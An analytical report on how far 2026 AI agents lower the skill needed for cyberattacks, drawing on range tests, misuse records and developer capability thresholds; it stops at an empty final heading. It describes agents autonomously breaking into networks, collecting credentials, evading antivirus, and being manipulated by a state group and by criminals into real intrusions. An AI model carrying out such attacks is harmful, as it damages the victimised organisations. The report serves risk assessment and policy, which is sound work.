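Breaking into a weakly defended network takes much less skill with a 2026 agent than it did with a 2025 chatbot. In several 2026 tests, agents completed whole attacks after receiving little more than a goal. But experts ran these tests, and in most of them nobody was trying to stop the attack.

### RAND's retest

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that an AI agent had solved each of the challenges from RAND's trial in under an hour. Almost no one in the trial had solved the harder ones, with or without a chatbot. The researchers used Claude Code with two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. They wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and otherwise had to step in only when a process hung.

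Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out complex attacks of this kind, and they note that a chatbot can help with the installation. This is an inference about novices, because the researchers ran the agent themselves. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a hung process. A novice might give up after the first failure or misread what the agent was doing, or might do just as well as the researchers. The study didn't test novices, so it can't be used to calculate their success rate or uplift. The retest does show that the prompt needs no expertise, so knowledgeable users have no advantage there.

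RAND's participants had used 2025 models as chatbots, while the retest used newer models inside an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from the newer models alone. If so, a 2026 chatbot would also have helped the participants more. This makes little difference to someone worried about the products now on sale, but it weakens the retest as evidence that autonomy in particular replaces skill.

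In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. If the published times and costs include that run, they slightly understate those of a fresh attack. Sperisen and colleagues warn that a company that only partly repairs a hacked system may leave the next attacker's agent a cheaper way in.

### From a few steps to whole networks

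AISI has tested how agents perform without human help on a series of increasingly difficult cyber ranges. Its study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One, called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other requires a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

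GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, each with a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). The best single run, which had a larger budget, reached step 22. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours to get that far and 14 hours for the whole attack. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

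Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". Each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps, and AISI saw no levelling off. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16. A 100-million-token run with that model costs about $85, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A user who knows nothing about networks can therefore get about six more steps by paying for more tokens.

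*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting results across a wide range of budgets for this reason. Results at large budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could achieve, and results at small budgets indicate what attackers with few resources could. An attacker's strength then depends partly on money, although $85 is a low barrier.

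In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By then, AISI had raised its estimate of the human completion time to 20 hours. The model failed on the industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems and never reached the industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the model had finished both ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished one of them, according to *10 Key Insights on AI Cyberattack Capabilities*.

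An agent with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs, so a user can partly make up for the low rate by paying for more attempts. On these ranges, a failed run cost only tokens, but on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders.

### The hardest range

AISI then built Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing commercially sensitive research. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its security design. The models started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. They had to take administrative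 control of the research systems without instructions on how to do it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it nearly completes The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from the single best run.

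Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The 12 successes limit how much an operator's skill could matter on this range. If the true success rate were below 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. So the agent alone probably succeeds at least 78% of the time, and even a perfect operator could add at most 22 percentage points. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, so an operator could have added about 70 points there. The best argument that autonomy replaces skill is that an expert can't improve much on an agent that nearly always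 succeeds, so a novice who leaves it alone does almost as well. But this limit applies only to the success rate, and an expert might still finish sooner or attack several companies at once.

It also applies only to Zero Energy, which was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of those services, so they effectively started with a foothold. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that its small size gave the models fewer possible ways in but also less to search.

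AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better software around the model or a human steering it could improve the results. According to Zorz, the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so Zero Energy is direct evidence only of what the models do alone.

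The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh warned that progress in AI had changed the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency's warning against treating the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet its security standards. It expects that defenders could usually detect such attacks. It advises organisations to repair internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

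### Choosing targets and giving directions

Range tests leave out the choice of target, because the evaluators pick the network and the goal. On Zero Energy, they also stated the goal in an expert's terms, telling the agent to recover the protected password of one particular administrator account. The agent could check whether it had succeeded. Somebody who only wants money has to decide whom to attack and what to take.

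Finding some kind of vulnerable system may take little skill. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that AI models from four large developers, including OpenAI and Google, reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. None of these tests measures the separate problem of choosing a victim worth attacking.

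*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on how much directions help once the target is fixed. The researchers tested six combinations of agent and model on 15 real web applications, with 110 known vulnerabilities between them, and on eight simulated company networks. In the basic condition, the agent received only an address. In the most informative condition, the researchers told it which web pages were vulnerable and in what way, or gave it a map of the network and a list of specific weaknesses. The table gives the results for the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex agent.

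| Share of tasks solved | Average run, no hints | At least one of three runs, no hints | Average run, detailed hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting web applications | 16.1% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through a network | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The hints doubled the success rate on web applications and raised it by nearly half on networks. A real operator would have to find the weaknesses before giving hints this good, so the increases probably overstate what an expert's advice would add. An expert who took over some of the work could add more.

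Running the agent three times produced about 70% of the same improvement on web applications and over 80% on networks. Rerunning it requires no knowledge of security, only money and patience, but each run gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

Liu and colleagues found mistakes that an experienced tester would probably have prevented. The agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, and 113 of the 156 machines were decoys outside any attack route. In one case, agents took over a company's internal wiki but failed to search it systematically for the credentials for the next system.

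Newer agents may need less help of this kind. Liu and colleagues stopped each task after two hours. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five, so none would have succeeded under that limit. But there are still tasks that the newer models can't do alone. The testing company Irregular asks models to find unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". On targets like those, an agent is useful mainly to someone who can do the parts it can't.

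### Building the software around the model

A model needs software that lets it run commands, keep track of its work and recover from errors. A skilled engineer can improve this software, and AISI expects its own results would be higher with such improvements. It is less clear how much a novice loses by being unable to make them. RAND used Claude Code as sold. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that would work for any task: larger budgets, repeated attempts, and automatic summaries when the record of earlier work grew too long.

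Whoever sets up the agent can still contribute some expertise. Liu and colleagues gave their agents a machine stocked with standard attack tools, added others based on their own penetration testing experience, and wrote short instructions for using them. A novice starting with an ordinary laptop would have to assemble all that or ask the agent to do it.

This kind of skill is also unusually easy to share, because once an expert publishes good software for running an agent, anyone can download it. CAI, the agent the student used in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, is open-source, so when an expert fixes a fault in it, every later user gets the fix. Experts who build their own software therefore keep their advantage only while the better version stays private.

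### Avoiding detection

Most cyber ranges have had no active defenders, so avoiding detection is the least tested of the operator's possible contributions. AISI said its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automatic protection on individual machines but still had no security team, human or AI, to respond. But some of Liu and colleagues' networks contain antivirus software or decoys, and some have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

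| Test | Defences | Who responds to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's challenges | Passive, vulnerable systems | Nobody |
| AISI's two earlier ranges | None, and no penalty for alerts | Nobody |
| Zero Energy | Hardened systems with automatic protection | Nobody |
| Liu and colleagues' networks | Antivirus software and decoys in some | An AI defender in some |

The agents could adapt to these defences. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they also repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs, which could have given the attack away. GPT-6 Astra may be better at avoiding detection. It solved 20 of Irregular's 22 smaller challenges at least once, and evasion is one of the three subjects they cover. However, solving a challenge once is weak evidence of stealth, because a single mistake can end an attack.

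Active defence might stop many attacks. Alias Robotics, the robotics security company that develops CAI, tested an automated defender that could close connections and change the network's rules during attacks by AI. Its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. The company has an interest in this result, and a test network has no employees whose work the defender can interrupt. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says the risk of such interruptions is one reason real defenders can't automate so freely, since a badly chosen firewall rule can do as much damage as an attack.

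The little evidence available gives some reason to doubt that an experienced operator would keep an agent quiet. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, experienced testers with an agent strayed outside their authorised targets far more often than those without one. An agent that works for hours issues more commands than a person can comfortably check. A cautious operator could restrict what the agent may do, which would slow it down, but measuring how much that helps would require testing skilled and unskilled operators against the same active defender. Sperisen and colleagues also want evaluations with active defenders, but warn that they are expensive to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

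### Judging results

Attackers need less judgment than defenders to know whether an agent has succeeded. In the blog post that Martin reports, Chismon notes that an exploit either works or doesn't, and that malicious software either contacts its owner or doesn't. Automated systems do well with clear signals like these. A defender who changes a setting, however, may never learn whether the change prevented anything.

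AISI's earlier tests made it even easier to judge whether an attempt had worked. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the evaluators told the model whether it had completed the task but gave it no feedback on partial progress. A real attacker gets no such message, though a successful break-in is usually obvious without one.

Knowing when to continue is harder, and even an experienced tester in the trial by Yu and colleagues stopped too early on an agent's advice. But software can prompt an agent to keep looking. Judging how valuable stolen documents are, or whether the victim has noticed, is harder to automate, and range tests end before anyone has to do it.

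### Getting the model to cooperate

AISI also removed an obstacle that ordinary users face when it disabled the safeguards. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped for safety reasons in 12 of Liu and colleagues' trials. In the university contest studied by Tang and colleagues, people with little AI experience received most of the refusals. If that pattern holds for attackers, safeguards restore some of the skill requirement that agents remove, mostly for novices. But they didn't prevent RAND's retest, which used models that anyone could buy.

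### Novices who have used agents

The case study of the student who used CAI comes closest to testing these ideas on a real novice. The work began at the end of 2024 and lasted almost a year. The agent mostly ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models in RAND's retest.

She solved four of the five challenges, but her account of how the agent helped her is more useful than her score. Before the study, she found hacking contests intimidating and didn't know how to begin one. The agent gave her an overview of possible approaches, suggested tools and put the tasks in order. She said the lack of structure was a bigger barrier than the technical work, which fits the idea that AI helped RAND's novices mainly by getting them started. By the end, she said she could do beginner-level tasks without help.

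She also had to rewrite prompts and investigate for herself when the agent's suggestions were too general. That took judgment, which she had probably gained from her years in IT. Her supervisor also knew the agent and its developers, who provided documentation and early access. Someone without these advantages might have done worse with the same tool, but the advantages might not have mattered with a 2026 agent that completes the whole attack unprompted.

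*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. If lack of skill had been the main thing holding attackers back, one might expect capable agents to have caused a visible rise in attacks. But attackers may need time to adopt the tools, safeguards may be stopping some of them, and victims often discover break-ins late. Many people who could now carry out an attack may also have no wish to.

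## Which attackers have gained most in practice?

Both state-backed spies and criminals with little apparent skill have broken into real organisations with AI's help. Records of these attacks can't show which group gained more, because the companies that catch attackers can't see what those attackers would have done without AI. The records do show what attackers ask AI to do and how far they get.

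### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because they knew enough about what the users had done. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

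| Part of the score | Maximum points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, warning signs from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's ability to help with the requested harm, and access through tools that can automate actions |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

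Much of the score measures how dangerous the activity was, although Guru and colleagues present it as a measure of how much AI helped. Suppose a professional and a beginner both use Claude to break into the same company and do the same damage. Only the professional could have done it alone, so the beginner received far more uplift. Yet the professional would get the higher score, because the scoring adds points for sophistication.

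The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. A fairly small rise in scores could produce this jump if many accounts had been just below the medium-risk cutoff. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average rise of about six points would produce it.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. Anthropic's models also improved during the year, and the vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same request from the same attacker could score higher in the second half. The higher score would reflect a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't show whether skilled or unskilled attackers benefited more.

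Guru and colleagues also conclude that more attackers are using AI, but neither a rising share of risky accounts nor a sample chosen for its detail can establish that. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers, since one attacker can open several accounts or return under a new name after a ban.

### Skill and the rest of the score

Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and tools. Guru and colleagues removed this grade from the score and found a correlation of 0.28 between the grade and the rest of the score. Differences in graded skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 41% of users in the less skilled half would still be in the upper half on the rest of the score.

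Low skill didn't stop many users from doing things that Anthropic considered dangerous. But the correlation is positive, so more skilled users tended to score somewhat higher. It is no evidence that novices gained more than experts.

The true correlation with skill may be stronger than 0.28, because random grading errors weaken the observed correlation. For example, an expert who writes a lazy prompt may be graded too low, and a novice whose agent uses tools competently may be graded too high. If the true correlation were 0.47, and random error made up half the variation in the skill grades and 30% of the variation in the other scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.28. Guru and colleagues also found that removing the skill grade barely changed the ranking of accounts, so the grade has little influence on the total, but it could still be inaccurate.

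The sample contains only people who used Anthropic's models and got caught. Skilled attackers may hide their intentions better or avoid commercial models altogether. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a China-linked group that Google suspects of running open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, where no AI company can monitor its prompts. If Anthropic catches clumsy users easily but skilled ones only when they do something serious, the skilled users in its data will look more dangerous than skilled attackers in general. That would raise the correlation, though errors in grading would lower it.

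### Hands-on work inside networks

Of the 832 banned accounts, 69% used AI to develop attack tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts so clearly. The number of different techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27).

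This finding is partly a result of how the score is calculated. The score gives impact points for real or likely consequences for a victim, and a user who is already inside a network usually has a victim. The link would probably appear even if AI had contributed little to the break-in.

Guru and colleagues also saw more users of low and medium skill using AI in live operations, as well as in preparation, in the second half of the year. RAND's novices, working with chatbots, had rarely got through the later stages of hard attacks, whereas 80% of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code, which can carry out those stages itself.

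Guru and colleagues don't say how many low-skilled users made this move or how many of them succeeded. They report that searches for user accounts on a target's systems became 8.9% more common between the two halves, while the development of attack tools fell by 12%. Both changes are consistent with less skilled users getting further into networks, but also with skilled attackers giving agents work they used to do by hand.

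The comparison between chatbots and agents is harder to interpret because users with only the chat interface scored about the same as those with only agentic tools, even though the formula gives agentic tools extra points. The extra points may be few, or the chat users in the sample may have been more dangerous in other respects. Either way, similar risk scores don't mean that chatbots and agents provide equal uplift.

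### Google's report on less-resourced attackers

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools. It draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, so it can include attackers that no AI company had caught.

Its main case is a criminal operation from the second quarter of 2026. The attacker, who was probably after money, first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. From there, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other parties, using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. It took less than six hours. The agents scanned for targets and fixed their own errors without an operator.

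According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, this gave the attacker a scale and speed more typical of larger groups with more resources. But a team with few resources can still be skilled, and this attacker had already got into a company's cloud systems and had playbooks ready for the agents. AI seems to have replaced the extra people a campaign like this would normally need, and there is no sign that it turned a beginner into a hacker.

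Press accounts disagree about who the attacker was. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that writes its own malware and has compromised several major sources of open-source code. SiliconANGLE does not name the attacker and discusses TeamPCP separately. If SecurityWeek is right, the best-known example of AI helping a less-resourced attacker involves a highly capable group.

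In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the growing underground market in AI tools had made it easier for less sophisticated, poorly resourced attackers to get started. But the existence of that market doesn't show that buyers use the tools successfully.

State-linked groups have had mixed results with agents. One China-linked group tried to build an automated system for probing networks, using Gemini to help design it, but didn't succeed, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Cybersecurity Dive reports that another built an automated system for exploiting weaknesses and for the work that follows a break-in. Other state-linked groups used AI for more ordinary jobs, such as researching targets, translating text and writing deceptive messages. These jobs take a lot of staff time, so a group with many targets could gain a good deal from AI's help without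 attempting anything it couldn't do before.

John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says it is now safe to assume that every attacker uses AI in some way and has benefited. If he is right, few attackers without AI remain for comparison, so researchers measuring uplift would have to run trials or compare attackers with their own activity before they had AI.

### A state group and some careless criminals

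Two cases involve attackers closer to the ends of the skill range. Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it that November. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into roughly 30 targets worldwide. Guru and colleagues, who call the group GTG-1002, report that it succeeded against government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

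The group's operators set the strategy, and the AI did most of the detailed work. It mapped the victims' systems, exploited weaknesses, collected credentials and decided what to examine next, without waiting for instructions. In one victim's systems, it gathered tens of thousands of internal records. A person then directed the final step, taking the data out.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many catalogued techniques as its 30. It stood out because it had built software that connected Claude Code to existing open-source security tools, so that the model could carry out one stage of an attack after another. Attackers with the skill to build that could probably have done much of the hacking themselves. AI probably helped them mainly by letting them attack more targets at once, but nobody has published an estimate of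 how many they would have managed without it.

*The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes criminals who seem to have been far less skilled. They used Cairn, an open-source agent that pursues whatever goal the user types in. NorForge, a consultancy that works on containing AI agents, could watch them because they had left their control panels open to anyone on the internet. Some of their instructions were as crude as "fetch credit cards", and Cairn did find credit cards and cryptocurrency.

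About 90% of the attacks failed. The criminals spent an average of $4.17 per target and about $50 per successful break-in. Cairn mostly exploited basic mistakes, such as services that didn't require users to log in.

Sanabria rates the criminals' technical ability as close to zero. That may be too harsh, because they had installed the agent and equipped it with tools from hacking contests. An expert who expects the agent to manage the task may also write only a short prompt, so short prompts don't prove ignorance. NorForge could see only the criminals who had failed to secure their panels, so Cairn's more careful users are missing from the evidence.

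Even so, the Cairn case is better evidence about unskilled attackers than any of Anthropic's scores. The instructions contained no expertise, so any expertise the attacks required came from the agent and its tools. RAND's researchers had already shown much the same on practice systems by giving an agent simple prompts, but the Cairn users attacked real companies, though badly protected ones.

A 10% success rate can be enough when targets are plentiful. Sanabria recalls that the criminals behind the 2016 Uber breach had collected more than 100,000 working logins but had time to use only two sets before their arrest. This case fits well with DFRLab's argument that attackers are scarcer than weaknesses. An agent that costs $50 per break-in lets a few criminals use far more of what they find, and lets other people carry out attacks too.

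Building the software around the model may not remain a barrier for long, although Guru and colleagues expect it to become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. GTG-1002 had to build its own software, but about a year later the Cairn users downloaded theirs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) advises defenders on fast intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agent software made for penetration testing.

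### Faster versions of familiar attacks

Sceptics think AI has mainly sped up attacks that were already common. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a round-up of research released around the Black Hat security conference in August, finds that deceptive messages, stolen credentials and badly configured systems remain the main risks. Google's findings partly support this view. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers saw no new hacking technique in the six-hour campaign, only faster and more independent use of old ones. They also hadn't seen attackers use AI to handle the whole process of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real targets without human help.

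Palo Alto Networks reached a similar conclusion from a test in which several agents attacked a deliberately misconfigured cloud system. The agents exploited well-known mistakes very quickly but didn't necessarily make new kinds of attack possible.

One exception appears in Google's May 2026 report, which documented what SiliconANGLE calls the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working attack on a flaw the software's maker didn't know about. Finding and exploiting such flaws has traditionally taken a lot of skill, so this is closer to making attackers better than to making them faster.

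The sceptics are probably right about methods, but that doesn't show who gained. Beginners who can now carry out attacks will mostly start with familiar ones, because those are the easiest. Suppose stolen credentials account for 83% of break-ins, the share that Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* gives for identity compromise in late 2025. If AI doubled the number of attackers and the newcomers used the same mix of methods as everyone else, there would be twice as many break-ins, and stolen credentials would still account for 83% of them.

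### Separating more attackers from better ones

The number of successful attacks is the number of attackers, multiplied by the number of targets each one tries and the success rate per target. If 1,000 attackers each try 10 targets and succeed 5% of the time, they break in 500 times. Doubling any of the three numbers gives 1,000 break-ins, so the total alone can't show whether AI brought in new attackers, sped up existing ones or made them more capable. Investigators would need to record all three numbers separately.

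| What the data would show | More attackers | Same attackers, faster | Same attackers, more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct attackers | More, many with no earlier record | No change | No change |
| Targets tried per attacker | No change or fewer | More | No change |
| Success against well-defended targets | No change or lower | No change | Higher |

All three changes could happen at once, and each column has practical problems. Victims rarely report failed attacks, so success rates are mostly unknown. Decoy systems that record every attempt would help, but they mainly attract attackers who don't choose their targets carefully. Counting attackers is also becoming harder, because investigators link attacks partly by the attackers' tools and habits, and two strangers who run the same public agent may leave similar traces.

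Public incident databases don't record what attackers could do before using AI. OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in one such database, is an AI-written summary of Google's September findings. It covers the types of attack and the limited human involvement, but not the attackers' earlier abilities. Treating the entry and Google's report as separate evidence would count the same attacks twice.

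AI companies could measure uplift better with data they already have. Anthropic could publish how many low-skilled accounts reached live operations in each half-year, and how many of those had a confirmed victim. It could also work with incident responders to follow attackers after a ban. If an experienced group continues at half its former speed while unskilled users stop, that would be good evidence that the unskilled users depended more on the model. The comparison would fail if the banned users switched to another model, so researchers would need to know what those users did next.

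## How should capability thresholds account for who gains?

AI developers have to decide how capable a model can become before they add safeguards, without good records of which attackers AI has helped. OpenAI's main threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help to novices, but its matching threshold for cyberattacks doesn't specify any kind of user. It is therefore unclear whether a model would meet the cyber threshold if it helped beginners a good deal or made a professional gang much more productive.

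### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels for each area of risk. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

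| Threshold | Whose gain counts | What the model can do | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, High | No particular user | Remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Secure the model, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use |
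| Cyber, Critical | No user needed | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | Secure the model and guard against misuse before outside release |
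| Biological and chemical, Critical | Experts, or no user | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle alone | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's High cyber threshold is unclear about whether automation is required or is only one example of removing a bottleneck. A chatbot that made thousands of criminals faster might qualify if automation is only an example, but not if it is required. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, interprets the threshold as requiring automation and objects that AI may massively strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

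The threshold also refers to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a date. Once attackers have adopted one capable agent, a second, equally capable agent removes no existing bottleneck. The biological threshold avoids this problem by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.

OpenAI has applied the cyber thresholds by looking more at the model than at its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and that the company began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, says the company could not rule out that an upcoming model,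 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI judged that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human direction. That finding does not take the user's skill into account. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which gives the company a chance to specify whose gains count.

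A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to specifying who the attacker is. OpenAI wrote it to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The second of its three cyber tiers covers substantial uplift to "small organizations", a term that specifies size but not skill, so it could describe five students or five former intelligence officers. The framework's definition of cyber risk covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as well as increasing the impact of attacks. It therefore includes both new attackers and stronger attackers, but OpenAI sets no skill level for either.

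The tiers treat help with known methods differently for cyberattacks and biological threats. A model can give "material technical assistance" to active cyberattacks that use known methods and still be in Tier 1, the lowest, whereas a model that enables novices to create a known biological threat is in Tier 2. So a model that helped novices use known hacking methods could stay in Tier 1 for cyber, as long as it didn't also remove the bottlenecks to attacking at scale.

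OpenAI gives a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as an example of severe harm. This measure suits rare, enormous attacks. If AI let novices carry out 10,000 extra attacks costing $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion. OpenAI could still count the total, since the single incident is only an example, but the $1 billion figure alone would draw attention towards expert attackers.

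### Other developers

Amazon's threshold is more explicit about skill than OpenAI's because it refers to a "moderately skilled actor". The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. A company that follows this advice has already decided whose gains it is assessing and could state this in its threshold.

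Anthropic has moved away from relying on fixed levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, explains that the first version of the company's policy matched capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Much of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review, while its notes on the old safety levels are in an appendix. Anthropic hasn't dropped thresholds altogether, and in May it revised one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

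A risk report can describe gains to novices, criminal groups and states separately, which a single pass-or-fail threshold can't do. But a report also leaves the company more freedom to decide how to respond to those gains.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches those levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment. If a company decides privately which attackers to consider, outsiders can't tell whether it has overlooked a group that gained a lot.

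### Why biology names the novice

OpenAI doesn't explain why it mentions novices in its biology threshold but not in its cybersecurity one, but the harms it associates with each suggest a reason. In biology, it worries that terrorist attacks with known agents will become more likely and more frequent. Few people can make such weapons, and one success could kill many people, so the risk depends largely on how many people are capable. In cybersecurity, it worries that automation will increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Criminals already attack companies every day, so a tool that lets each of them attack ten times as many companies adds far more harm than one more competent beginner.

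Biological and cyber misuse also require different work from the user. Somebody making a biological weapon needs practical laboratory skills even if the model's advice is perfect. In a cyberattack, an agent can do the technical work itself, as RAND's retest showed on practice systems, so the user's skill can become irrelevant. OpenAI's Critical level for biology allows for the same possibility if a model controls laboratory equipment.

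These are good reasons to give automation more weight in cyber thresholds, but not to leave novices out, because enough new attackers also increase the volume of attacks.

### Measuring which stages become cheaper

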